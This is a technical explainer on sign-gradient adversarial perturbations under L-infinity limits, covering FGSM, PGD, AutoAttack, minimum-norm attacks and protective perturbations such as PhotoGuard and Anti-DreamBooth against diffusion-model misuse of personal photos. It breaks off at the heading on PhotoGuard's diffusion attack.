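# Sign-gradient perturbations under an L-infinity limit: visibility, strength and averaging over diffusion timesteps

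## Pixel changes, distance limits and how a diffusion model generates an image

A sign-gradient perturbation is a small change to a digital image that makes a neural network handle the image badly, while a person sees little or no difference. Its maker works out whether raising or lowering each number in the image pushes the network towards the wrong result, then changes the number in that direction by no more than a set limit. Researchers first built such perturbations to fool image classifiers. Since 2023 people have also used them against diffusion models, the networks behind much of today's image generation. In these cases, the person who wants the perturbation is usually the photo's owner.

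An owner may perturb a photo to make it harder to misuse. Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, describe someone who downloads a stranger's photo and edits it maliciously with an off-the-shelf model. They concede that nobody can rule this out, since Photoshop already allowed it, and aim only to make it harder. Le, Phung and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-DreamBooth*, worry about fake news and harmful pictures of a particular person. They propose that users perturb each photo before publishing it and keep the original private. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *I2V-DETACH*, have the same concern about models that turn one photo into a video. A perturbation added for such reasons is called a protective perturbation. The survey by Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024), *Protective Perturbations against Unauthorized Data Usage in Diffusion-based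 Image Generation*, calls the photo's owner the defender and the model's user the attacker. This reverses the roles in the literature the mathematics comes from, where whoever perturbed the image was the attacker.

### The image, the loss and the gradient

A colour image 512 pixels wide and 512 pixels high has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, which gives 512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 values in total. These values can be written as a list, x. A perturbation, δ, is a list of the same length, and adding it to x gives the perturbed image, x + δ.

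The loss is a single number that grows as the model does worse at its task. For a classifier, it is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels has 786,432 numbers, one for each pixel value. Each number is a slope that gives how fast the loss rises when that pixel value increases slightly and the others stay fixed. Training uses the gradient with respect to the network's weights to change those weights, while perturbing an image changes the pixels and leaves the weights fixed. A sign-gradient step uses only the sign of each slope and moves every pixel value up or down by the same amount.

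### Measuring the size of a change

Carlini and Wagner (2016) describe the usual distances in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, and two of them matter for the cases below. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

Suppose one perturbation changes four grey pixels by +4, −4, +4 and −4. Its L-infinity norm is 4 and its L2 norm is √(16 + 16 + 16 + 16) = 8. Another perturbation changes the first pixel by +8 and leaves the other three unchanged, so its L-infinity and L2 norms are both 8. An L-infinity limit of 4 therefore allows only the first perturbation, although both have the same L2 norm.

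That limit is the radius, written ε (η in some papers). It caps the change to each pixel value but not the number of values that change, so the total change to a full-size image can be large. If all 786,432 values move by 8 steps out of 255, the L2 norm of the change is about 7,090, roughly 28 times the norm of switching a single value from 0 to 255.

Some perturbations use only part of the change the limit allows. The root-mean-square change, which is the L2 norm divided by the square root of the number of values, gives the typical size of a change. Dividing it by the radius ε gives the share of the radius used. With ε = 4, the perturbation +4, −4, +4, −4 has a share of 1. The perturbation +4, 0, 0, 0 has the same L-infinity norm but a share of only 0.5, and it would probably be harder to notice. Carlini and Wagner note that no distance of this kind matches human perception perfectly. A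 change of 8 steps may be visible in a clear sky but not in foliage.

### Pixel scales, and what a radius of 0.05 means

Image files normally store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, but networks mostly work on other scales. Carlini and Wagner report distances on a scale from 0 to 1, and Lee and colleagues clip their images to that range. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, rescale the values to run from −1 to 1. That range is twice as wide, so the same radius allows half the change in pixel value. Multiplying a radius by 255 and dividing by the width of the scale converts it to steps of 1/255.

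| Scale | Width | Size of one 1/255 step | A radius of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.0039 | 12.75/255 |
| −1 to 1 | 2 | 0.0078 | 6.4/255 |

Papers don't always state the scale of their pixel values. Le and colleagues give their default radius as 0.05 without naming a scale, which leaves a factor of two uncertain in the limit on how visible the change can be. Writing the radius as a fraction doesn't always resolve this, because code that applies 8/255 to an image running from −1 to 1 allows changes of only four steps rather than eight. Lee and colleagues also use 8/255, but they clip to the range from 0 to 1, so their limit is eight steps. *Foolbox* (2017), a software library for testing models against perturbed inputs, removes the ambiguity by dividing pixel values by the width of the allowed range before it measures any distance.

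### Measures of visibility and of success

The radius is a limit that the maker sets in advance. To report how much an image actually changed, most papers use PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

MSE is the mean squared change on the 0-to-255 scale. A higher PSNR means a smaller change. The root of the MSE is the root-mean-square change, so the formula can also be written with the radius in it:

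PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(255 / (share of the radius used × ε))

with ε in steps of 1/255. The radius thus sets a floor. At 8/255 no perturbation can push the PSNR below 30.1 dB, because that is the value when every pixel value moves the full distance, and each halving of the radius lifts the floor by 6 dB. For a radius of 0.05 the floor is 26.0 dB on the 0-to-1 scale and 32.0 dB on the −1-to-1 scale. Read backwards, the formula gives the share of the radius used from a published PSNR, provided the scale is known.

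SSIM (structural similarity index) compares the brightness, contrast and structure of small windows in the two images, and equals 1 when the images are identical. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) runs both images through a classification network and adds up the weighted differences between their activations at several layers. *AEROBLADE* (2024) sets out this computation step by step. Despite its name, LPIPS is a distance, so it equals 0 for identical images.

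*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) introduced LPIPS because the older measures often disagree with people. Blurring a picture, for instance, changes its appearance drastically but its pixel values little. On a dataset with 484,000 human judgements, neural network features agreed with people far better than measures such as SSIM did.

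The three measures don't always improve together, so how much better an image appears to be can depend on which one is used. *I2VShield* (2026), a defence against image-to-video models, compares photos protected with and without an extra training term meant to keep them looking natural. The term improved SSIM substantially, from 0.68 to 0.79, and raised PSNR from 30.5 to 32.7 dB, but LPIPS barely changed, from 0.33 to 0.32.

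Whether a high PSNR or SSIM score is good depends on which images are being compared. The owner wants a protected photo to be very similar to the original. Salman and colleagues also use these metrics to compare the model's edits of protected photos with its edits of unprotected ones, where low similarity counts as success.

For faces, Le and colleagues use two further measures on the generated images. FDFR (face detection failure rate) is the share of generated images in which a face detector finds no face. ISM (identity score matching) uses the features of a face-recognition network to compare each detected face with the average of the real person's clean photos. Le and colleagues describe ISM as a cosine distance, but their scores behave like a similarity, since they are highest for undefended photos and a good defence lowers them. ISM covers only images with a detected face, so it is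 best read alongside FDFR.

### How a diffusion model learns and generates

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, greatly reduced the computation this takes by having the model work on a smaller array, the latent, instead of on pixels. In their latent diffusion model, an encoder compresses the image into a latent, and a decoder turns latents back into images. Stable Diffusion, the openly released model that both Salman and colleagues and Le and colleagues use, shrinks each side by a factor of 8 and keeps four numbers per position, so the 786,432 values of a 512 × 512 colour image become 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384. When a user gives such a model a perturbed photo, the perturbation reaches the denoising network only through the encoder.

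Training needs noisy examples, and a formula produces them in one go:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · n

Here x_0 is the clean image (or its latent, in a latent model) and n is random Gaussian noise. Papers usually write ε for both this noise and the radius; using n for the noise avoids confusion. As the timestep t goes from 1 to T, typically 1,000, ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0. Under Ho and colleagues' schedule, the image has a weight of 0.95 and the noise 0.32 at t = 100. At t = 500, the weights are 0.28 and 0.96. At t = 1,000, the image's weight is 0.006, so the result is practically all noise.

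The network receives x_t and t, usually with a text prompt, and predicts the noise. Its loss is the squared error of that prediction,

L = average of ‖n − n_θ(x_t, t)‖²

where n_θ is the network's prediction and the average runs over training images, noise draws and timesteps picked uniformly at random.

An owner can freeze the network and change the pixels to increase this loss, which makes the prediction worse. The loss and its gradient with respect to the pixels differ at every timestep, but one perturbation has to work for all of them. The perturbation δ is part of x_0, so the formula multiplies it by √ᾱ_t, which shrinks as t grows. In a model that works directly on pixels, with Ho and colleagues' schedule, a change of 8/255 is about a fifth of the typical size of the noise at t = 100 and less than a fiftieth at t = 500. In a latent model, the encoder may magnify the change first, but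 √ᾱ_t then scales it in the same way.

Generation runs the other way, starting from pure noise at t = T. At each step the network predicts the noise, and the sampler (the procedure that drives generation) removes part of it and moves to a lower t. In a latent model, the decoder turns the final latent into pixels. Samplers often skip most of the thousand timesteps to save time.

Ho and colleagues looked at the network's running guess of the finished image during this process and found that large-scale features appear first and details last. The layout settles in the high-noise stage, at the start of generation, when t is large. Fine detail settles in the low-noise stage, at the end, when t is small. This is consistent with *PG-MAP* (2026), a method for steering images during generation, in which early changes grow through the remaining steps and produce structurally different images, whereas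 late changes make small local adjustments.

The numbering of timesteps varies more between papers than the stages do. *Adversarial Distribution Matching for Diffusion Distillation Towards Efficient Image and Video Synthesis* (2025) follows the usual convention, in which larger t means more noise. *Less Noise, More Motion* (2026) has noise at t = 0 and data at t = 1. It uses flow matching, a close relative of diffusion that mixes data and noise linearly and trains the network to predict the difference between them. The direction also varies within flow matching, since the 2025 paper describes it with noise at t = 1.

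In *DRIFT*, Tae and Lee (2026) number their steps from 0, which starts from pure noise, up to the last step before the finished output. When Lee and colleagues draw timesteps from the first 10% of denoising, they mean the high-noise stage, although a reader could easily take "first" to mean small t. Checking which steps a paper treats as noisy is safer than relying on the step numbers.

### Editing a photo and fine-tuning on a person

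People can misuse a photo with a diffusion model in two ways. One is editing, where the user gives the model the photo and a prompt, and often a mask marking the region to change. Salman and colleagues explain that the model then adds noise to the photo's latent and denoises from there, whereas ordinary generation starts from random noise. Editing doesn't change the model's weights.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights. *DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) continues a model's training on three to five photos of one subject, each captioned with a rare made-up word and the subject's class, as in "a [V] dog". Training on so few photos could leave the model unable to generate other dogs, so the method adds a second loss term on about a thousand dog pictures that the original model generated. Training takes about 1,000 iterations and five minutes on one Nvidia A100 GPU. The user can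 then generate the subject in any scene by including the made-up word in the prompt, without supplying the photos again. Le and colleagues set out to stop the misuse of this method on photos of people.

Fine-tuning is harder for the photo's owner to disrupt than editing. An editing model exists before the photo is published, and if it is openly available, the owner can compute gradients on the same model that will be used to edit the photo. With DreamBooth, the model to be disrupted doesn't exist until someone trains it on the perturbed photos. The owner has to compute gradients on a stand-in, called the surrogate model, and hope that the later model resembles it closely enough.

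## One step and many steps on an image classifier

An image classifier is a simpler target than a diffusion model because it has a single loss instead of one for every timestep, and success is easy to define, since the label is either right or wrong. Most of the evidence on how many steps to take comes from work on classifiers, which treats a perturbation as stronger if it leaves the classifier with lower accuracy on the perturbed images.

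### Why the best step uses only the signs

Suppose for a moment that the loss is exactly linear in the pixel values, with slopes w₁ to w_n. A perturbation δ then raises the loss by

w · δ = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + w_nδ_n

Under an L-infinity limit, each δᵢ can lie anywhere between −ε and +ε, whatever the others do, so each term can be maximised separately. A term is largest when δᵢ has the same sign as wᵢ and the full size ε, which makes it ε|wᵢ|. The best perturbation is therefore

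δ = ε · sign(w), with a gain of ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_n|)

The sum in brackets is the L1 norm of w.

Suppose the loss has slopes of 0.5, −0.1, 0.2 and −0.4 per step of 1/255 at four pixels, and the radius is 4 steps. The best perturbation is +4, −4, +4, −4, which raises the loss by 4 × 1.2 = 4.8. An L2 limit instead restricts the sum of the squared changes, so the best perturbation changes each pixel in proportion to its slope.

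| Perturbation | Changes | Largest change | L2 norm | Gain in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign pattern | +4, −4, +4, −4 | 4 | 8 | 4.8 |
| Best for an L2 limit of 8 | +5.9, −1.2, +2.4, −4.7 | 5.9 | 8 | 5.4 |
| The same, shrunk to fit a radius of 4 | +4, −0.8, +1.6, −3.2 | 4 | 5.4 | 3.7 |

For the same L2 norm, the L2 solution gains more than the sign pattern, but it breaks the L-infinity limit. When scaled down to fit that limit, it gains less. The sign pattern moves the second pixel by the full four steps for a gain of only 0.4, because under an L-infinity limit, leaving that pixel unchanged wouldn't allow any other pixel to change more. Sign-gradient perturbations therefore cover the whole image, including smooth areas, where they are easiest to see.

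The gain also grows with the number of pixel values, n. If the slopes have an average size of m, the gain is ε · m · n, while no value changes by more than ε. A random pattern of +ε and −ε is about as visible, but its contributions mostly cancel. Its average gain is zero, and for slopes of equal size its typical gain, up or down, is ε · m · √n. For a 512 × 512 colour image, which has 786,432 values, the sign pattern's gain is therefore about 887 times the typical gain from random noise.

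### The fast gradient sign method

A real network isn't linear, but its gradient describes it well close to the original image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, put the gradient in place of w and called the result the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x)

FGSM needs one gradient computation, whereas the existing method relied on an optimisation that took much more computation. Many researchers blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks for their vulnerability to these perturbations, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the networks were too linear. For logistic regression, which is linear up to its final squashing function, FGSM gives the exact worst-case perturbation within the limit. Their logistic regression model for telling handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of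 1.6% on clean images and 99% on images perturbed by FGSM at a radius of 0.25 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale.

Goodfellow and colleagues' best-known example is a photo of a panda, which the GoogLeNet network labelled a gibbon after a change of 0.007 per pixel value. They equate this with the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, after GoogLeNet's conversion of the pixel values. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a change of 0.25 per pixel produced error rates of 99.9% in a simple softmax classifier and 89.4% in a deeper "maxout" network. That change is about 64/255, far more than would be acceptable on a photo. They justify it by noting that MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank, so people can still read the digits.

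The same experiments also show that random noise bears little resemblance to the sign pattern. Training the maxout network on images with a random +ε or −ε in each pixel left its error rate on FGSM images at 86.2%. Training it on FGSM images instead cut that to 17.9%. Training on adversarially perturbed images, known as adversarial training, is still the main defence.

Carlini and Wagner note that FGSM was designed to be fast, not to find the smallest successful perturbation. Increasing its radius also adds little to its effect. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tested it against Inception v3, a 1,000-category ImageNet classifier, on all 50,000 validation images. A radius of 2/255 halved top-1 accuracy, and larger radii up to 32/255 changed it very little. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018)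 puts the error rate at about 63–69% across that range.

The ImageNet result seems to contradict the common advice, found in TensorFlow's tutorial *Adversarial example using FGSM*, that a larger ε makes the network easier to fool and the change easier to see. The advice holds on MNIST, where accuracy in Inkawhich (2018), *Adversarial Example Generation*, falls steadily from 98.7% without a perturbation to 16.5% at a radius of 0.3. The ImageNet result probably differs because FGSM computes the signs once, at the original image, and a larger radius only scales up the same pattern. Many of those signs may be wrong far from the original image. The change still becomes more visible as the radius grows. If every pixel value moves the full distance, going from 2/255 to 32/255 lowers the PSNR from 42 to 18 dB.

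### Repeating the step

The remedy is to take smaller steps and recompute the signs after each one. Kurakin and colleagues called this the basic iterative method. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, added a random start and used the name projected gradient descent, or PGD. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Set δ to zero, or draw each of its values at random between −ε and +ε.
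2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image, x + δ.
3. Add α to each value of δ where the slope is positive, and subtract α where it is negative.
4. Clip each value of δ to the range from −ε to +ε, then clip x + δ to the valid pixel range.
5. Repeat from line 2 until the chosen number of steps is complete.

Swapping the signs in line 3 lowers the loss instead of raising it. The clipping in line 4 is the projection. With a radius of 8, a pixel value of 253 can end up anywhere from 245 to 255, because 255 is the largest valid value.

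An attack's name does not reliably indicate whether it starts from a random point. The software library *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) implements the basic iterative method as L-infinity PGD without random initialisation, while many later papers use "PGD" for either version. The random start affects how visible the perturbation is, as the run below shows.

Line 3 discards the size of each slope. Rescaling the pixel values or multiplying the loss by a positive constant therefore leaves the signs unchanged, provided the gradient doesn't become too small for the computer to represent. Because size is discarded, adding several gradients before taking the sign also differs from adding their signs, which matters when DADiff averages gradients over 25 timesteps.

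### A run with a radius of 8/255 and steps of 2/255

A radius of 8/255 with steps of 2/255 is a common setting. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) still uses it, with ten steps, to perturb training images. The table follows four invented pixels, each starting at zero. Pixel A's slope always points up. Pixel B's slope keeps changing sign after the second step. Pixel C's slope points down for four steps and then up, and pixel D's points down for one step and then up.

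| After step | A | B | C | D | L-infinity norm | Share of the radius used | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | +2 | −2 | −2 | 2 | 0.25 | 42.1 dB |
| 2 | +4 | +4 | −4 | 0 | 4 | 0.43 | 37.3 dB |
| 3 | +6 | +2 | −6 | +2 | 6 | 0.56 | 35.1 dB |
| 4 | +8 | +4 | −8 | +4 | 8 | 0.79 | 32.1 dB |
| 5 | +8 | +2 | −6 | +6 | 8 | 0.74 | 32.7 dB |
| 6 | +8 | +4 | −4 | +8 | 8 | 0.79 | 32.1 dB |

No pixel can reach the limit in fewer than ε/α = 4 steps. After that, the L-infinity norm stays at 8 as long as any pixel remains at the limit, but the perturbation keeps changing. Pixel C turns back, and pixel D reaches the limit only at step 6. FGSM would have used the signs from the first row and moved all four pixels by 8 at once. Pixel D would have ended at −8, on the opposite side from where the iterative method puts it.

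Taking at least ε/α steps therefore guarantees only that the perturbation can reach the limit. Kurakin and colleagues changed each value by 1 per step and ran for ε + 4 or 1.25ε steps, whichever was smaller. At a radius of 8, that is ten steps, two more than the minimum needed to reach the limit. A random start can double the minimum to 2ε/α, because a pixel that begins at −8 needs eight steps of 2 to reach +8, while one that begins at 0 needs four.

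### How the number of steps affects visibility

FGSM moves every pixel by the full radius, except those whose gradient is exactly zero and those too close to black or white to move that far. At 8/255, its PSNR is therefore close to 30.1 dB, the lowest value the limit permits. Despite this distortion, FGSM is still weaker than a multi-step attack, since many of its moves go in directions that later gradients would have corrected.

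When the iterative method starts from zero, it uses at most a quarter of the radius after one step of 2/255. This share tends to rise with further steps, so distortion can grow between the fourth step and the tenth even though the L-infinity norm is the same at both. The share eventually stops rising because pixels whose gradients keep the same sign stay at the limit, while the others move around inside it. If every sign were random, with positive and negative equally likely, the share would settle at about 0.65 with these settings.

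A random start draws each value uniformly between −ε and +ε, so the perturbation has a root-mean-square size of ε/√3, or about 0.58ε, before the first gradient step. Starting from zero is better for getting a faint perturbation in a few steps.

In *PGD-Imp*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) ran ordinary PGD against ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, with a radius of 2/255. The PSNR was 43.7 dB after 10 steps and 44.0 dB after 100, so the image was slightly less distorted after the longer run. By the PSNR formula, the root-mean-square change was about 0.83 of the limit after 10 steps and 0.80 after 100. The distortion seems to grow in the first few steps, roughly until the limit is within reach, and further steps then add computing time but little distortion.

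The share of pixels at a limit also depends on step size. With α = 2ε, every step moves every pixel to one of the two limits, so the share stays near 1. Smaller steps can leave pixels between the limits if their gradients change sign from step to step. Kurakin and colleagues observed this at a radius of 32/255, where the iterative perturbations appeared finer than those of FGSM and did not always reach the limit.

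Finer perturbations can also be more fragile. Kurakin and colleagues printed images that Inception v3 misclassified with high confidence, photographed the prints with a phone and classified the photos. At 16/255, printing and photographing restored the right label for 5% of the FGSM images and 60% of the iterative ones. Blur, added noise and JPEG compression also undid iterative perturbations more often than FGSM ones. They argue that this happens because iterative methods rely on subtle adjustments between pixels, which the camera destroys. A protected photo that people will resize and share may therefore need a coarser perturbation than the one that works best on the untouched file.

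### What additional steps gain

Mądry and colleagues measured the effect of using more attack steps against a network that classifies images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images in ten classes. They had trained the network against seven-step PGD with steps of 2/255. The radius was 8/255 throughout.

| Perturbation | Accuracy | Points lost per additional gradient |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | – |
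| FGSM, one step | 56.1% | 31.2 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% | 1.0 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% | 0.3 |

A single gradient step causes most of the damage, and going from 7 steps to 20 adds less than going from 1 to 7. The loss also rises quickly and then levels off.

These numbers come from a network trained to resist this procedure. Later steps add much less on an undefended network. In the runs by Li and colleagues, ten steps at 2/255 already fooled ResNet-50 on every image, so the other ninety could not raise the success rate. Kurakin and colleagues saw something similar on ImageNet in 2016, when the true label was among the top five guesses for 58% of FGSM images at 8/255 and 31% of iterative ones. They used only 102 images for each setting, so small differences mean little, but this one is large.

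Instead of running more steps, an attacker can restart from another random point and keep the best result. On an adversarially trained MNIST network with a radius of 0.3, Mądry and colleagues measured 93.2% accuracy under 40 steps and 91.8% under 100. Twenty restarts of 40 steps lowered it to 90.4%, and twenty of 100 steps to 89.3%. Restarts reduced accuracy more than extra steps did, but they also used far more computation, with 800 gradients per image for the 40-step runs and 2,000 for the 100-step runs.

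To test how much the starting point matters, they restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of five images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, but the perturbations were nearly as far apart as random points within the limit and mostly at right angles to one another. They took this as evidence that gradient-based methods are unlikely to find much stronger perturbations than PGD does. It also suggests that an image has many perturbations of about equal strength, which would make it possible to choose one that is harder to see.

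### Step size, loss and AutoAttack

PGD can level off because it is stuck, which weakens the evidence for a plateau. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed that runs with a fixed step size tend to stall below the highest attainable loss, whatever that size is. They conclude that the number of iterations is a misleading measure of strength. A hundred steps of the wrong size may produce a weaker attack than twenty of a better size.

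Their replacement, Auto-PGD, adjusts the step size during the run. The step size starts at 2ε, large enough to cross the whole permitted range. Auto-PGD checks its progress at fixed points, which in a run of 100 iterations are iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the updates since the last check raised the loss, or if the step size wasn't halved at the last check and the best loss hasn't improved since. After each halving, it returns to the best image found. Large steps explore the permitted range early, and small ones refine the result later. Each update also carries over part of the previous one.

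Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of ordinary PGD on 43 defended models. The six versions used steps of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without the carry-over. When all the attacks used the standard cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. The margin was modest, with an average accuracy of 54.0% under Auto-PGD and 54.8% under the fixed version that most often did best, which used steps of ε/4. At a radius of 8/255, ε/4 equals the 2/255 step used in the run above, so this common setting was a good one.

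Changing the loss made a bigger difference. When a classifier is almost certain of the right label, the gradients of the cross-entropy loss become so small that the computer rounds them to zero, and a zero gradient has no sign to follow. On one CIFAR-10 model this happened for nearly every pixel value, so PGD barely changed the image and the model appeared robust. Dividing the model's output scores by a constant, which doesn't change its decisions, restored the gradients and exposed the weakness.

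Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio loss avoids this problem. It divides the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring wrong class by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so the overall scale cancels. Switching to this loss lowered average accuracy under Auto-PGD from 54.0% to 48.5%, while a better step-size rule lowered it by one or two points. Part of that difference probably comes from models whose cross-entropy gradients vanish, but it is still a reason to examine the loss as well as tune α.

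Auto-PGD is the core of AutoAttack, now the standard test of a defended classifier. AutoAttack runs four methods and counts an image as correctly classified only if all of them fail:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss
- Auto-PGD with the new loss, aimed at each of nine wrong classes in turn
- FAB, which looks for the nearest misclassified image
- Square Attack, which tries up to 5,000 changes without using gradients

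AutoAttack's gradient-based methods run for 100 iterations, and the user has no settings to choose. Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 published models and lowered the accuracy of 13 of them by more than 10%.

Ordinary PGD still overstates robustness. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a CIFAR-10 network with 51.3% accuracy under 50-step PGD and 42.4% under AutoAttack, both at 8/255. One-step tests can overstate robustness much more, because networks trained only on FGSM images sometimes learn to resist that single step and no other attack. In the same paper, a network trained this way classified 80% of clean images correctly and none under AutoAttack at 12/255.

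AutoAttack measures strength at a given radius, regardless of how much of that radius the perturbation uses. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers, cites earlier criticism that AutoAttack's perturbations alter images enough to be easily detected. AutoAttack is therefore a poor choice for photos that have to look untouched, though it is a good test for models.

### Robust accuracy at 8/255 in 2026

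The usual radius for CIFAR-10 is still 8/255. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), a study of fast adversarial training, uses ten-step PGD to select the best checkpoint of each network and AutoAttack for the final evaluation. The selected networks reach about 50% accuracy under AutoAttack.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended models by their accuracy under AutoAttack and also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular defence. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the leaderboard's 98 CIFAR-10 models for this radius. On average, they classify 87.5% of clean images and 53.4% of perturbed ones correctly. The best model reaches 75.3% on perturbed images and 93.6% on clean ones, while the best network without adversarial training classifies 99.5% of clean images correctly.

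*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) set a record of 73.7% by training on 500 million samples. The leading model, from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), raised the record to 75.3% by suppressing small variations in the internal features of an adversarially trained network. Even after such large-scale training, changes of at most eight steps per pixel value cause errors on about a quarter of the test images.

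Attacks with a smaller radius are far easier to withstand. Huang and colleagues' best model scores 95.1% on clean images, 91.7% under AutoAttack at 2/255 and 72.0% at 8/255. Without adversarial training, nearly all networks fall below 10% accuracy under AutoAttack, according to *Beyond Accuracy*.

### Stopping as soon as the label changes

Most of an 8/255 radius is therefore unnecessary against an undefended classifier. Li and colleagues made two changes to ordinary PGD so that their attack, PGD-Imp, would use as little of the radius as possible.

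PGD-Imp starts from the original image, without random noise, and replaces the fixed step with growing steps that add up to exactly ε. No pixel can change by more than ε, so the method needs no projection. After each step, it rounds the image to whole pixel values, as saving it to a file would, and stops once some value has changed and the classifier gets the label wrong.

With a radius of 8/255 and up to 100 iterations, the first steps are very small. Rounding removes any change smaller than 0.5/255, and the attack can't make a change that large until around the 25th iteration. The runs against ResNet-50 ended after 34 iterations on average, with every image misclassified, no pixel value changed by more than 1/255 and a PSNR of 52.9 dB. At that PSNR, about a third of the pixel values have changed by 1/255 and the rest are unchanged, so the nominal radius of 8/255 is a very poor guide to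 how the images look.

Their comparison at a radius of 2/255 separates the two changes:

| Version | Average iterations | Images misclassified | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 100 | 100% | 44.0 dB |
| With growing steps | 100 | 99.9% | 47.0 dB |
| With early stopping | 9.9 | 100% | 47.8 dB |
| With both | 56.3 | 99.9% | 53.3 dB |

Taking very small steps and stopping early each help on their own, but together they help by more than the sum of their separate effects, since early stopping works best when the next step is tiny. These two changes provide most of the benefit, and the shape of the step schedule matters less. At a radius of 8/255, with steps that add up to ε, equal steps gave 52.3 dB, growing steps 52.9 dB and shrinking steps 51.6 dB.

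The drawback is that the perturbation ends just past the point where the label changes, with no margin for later processing other than rounding. Li and colleagues tested it with full access to undefended classifiers, so their results don't show how well it would work against a different model or after compression.

### Searching for the smallest radius

A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, whereas PGD searches for the most damaging perturbation within a fixed radius, such as 8/255. One run of a minimum-norm attack on a set of images gives a distance for each image, which is the size of the smallest perturbation found. The share of distances above any chosen radius is the model's accuracy at that radius, while PGD would need a new run for every radius.

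*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor et al., 2021) sorts existing attacks into three groups. Some, such as Carlini and Wagner's, minimise a weighted mix of perturbation size and the classifier's confidence, and need many steps to find the right weighting for each image. Others, such as FAB, move along the boundary between two labels towards the original image. The third group, which includes the paper's own method, FMN, runs PGD while changing the radius.

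FMN starts with a radius of zero and estimates the distance to the decision boundary. Its loss is the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring wrong class, and the label changes when that lead falls below zero. As derived at the start of this section, a radius of ε can reduce the lead by about ε times the L1 norm of the lead's gradient, so the required radius is roughly the lead divided by that norm. If the slopes of the four pixels above were slopes of the lead, the norm would be 1.2, and a lead of 3 would give an estimate of 3/1.2 = 2.5 steps.

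The method then alternates between moving the image and adjusting the radius. It shrinks the radius by a small percentage while the label is wrong, to test whether a smaller perturbation is enough, and increases it slightly when the label becomes right again. These adjustments become smaller over the run, so the image crosses back and forth over the boundary by smaller and smaller distances. FMN returns the smallest successful perturbation. Its steps follow the gradient scaled to a fixed length rather than the gradient's sign, so pixels with small gradients change less from the start.

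Pintor and colleagues found that, under an L-infinity limit on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, FMN needed less computation than earlier minimum-norm attacks and usually produced perturbations that were as small or smaller.

Both PGD-Imp and minimum-norm attacks need a clear test of success that they can run after every step. For an image classifier, the test is whether the label has changed. A diffusion model's output worsens gradually, so someone protecting a photo would first have to decide how bad an edit must be to count as a failure, and each check would require generating an image. Fixing the radius and number of steps in advance avoids that decision but may change the photo more than necessary.

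## PhotoGuard: perturbing the encoder or the whole generation process

PGD perturbs an image to raise or lower a loss. For a classifier, that loss is computed from the label. An edited photo has no single right answer, so anyone applying PGD to a diffusion model must first choose a loss. Two research groups made different choices at about the same time. AdvDM, which Peng and colleagues consider the earliest protective perturbation, raises the model's training loss at randomly drawn timesteps. PhotoGuard, by Salman and colleagues, lowers the distance to a chosen target.

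### The encoder attack

PhotoGuard comes in two versions. The encoder attack looks for the perturbation that solves

minimise ‖E(x + δ) − z_target‖², with no pixel value changing by more than ε

where E is the model's encoder and z_target is the latent of a target image, for example a plain grey one. If the attack works, people still see the original photo, but its latent resembles that of a grey square, and the model has little of the photo left to edit.

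The encoder attack's gradient passes only through the encoder. The loss involves no prompt, timestep or added noise, so the attack is almost as simple as one on a classifier. *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (2026) includes it as a baseline, with a radius of 12/255 and 100 steps of 2/255 from a random start.

Grey may not be the best target image. Peng and colleagues report that Mist, a successor to AdvDM, found this kind of attack sensitive to the choice of target and recommended an image with high contrast and sharp edges.

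The encoder attack also doesn't stop the model from following the prompt. When Salman and colleagues perturbed a photo of two men and asked for "Two men in a wedding", the model still produced two men in wedding suits, although visible artefacts showed that the image had been edited.

### The diffusion attack and its memory cost

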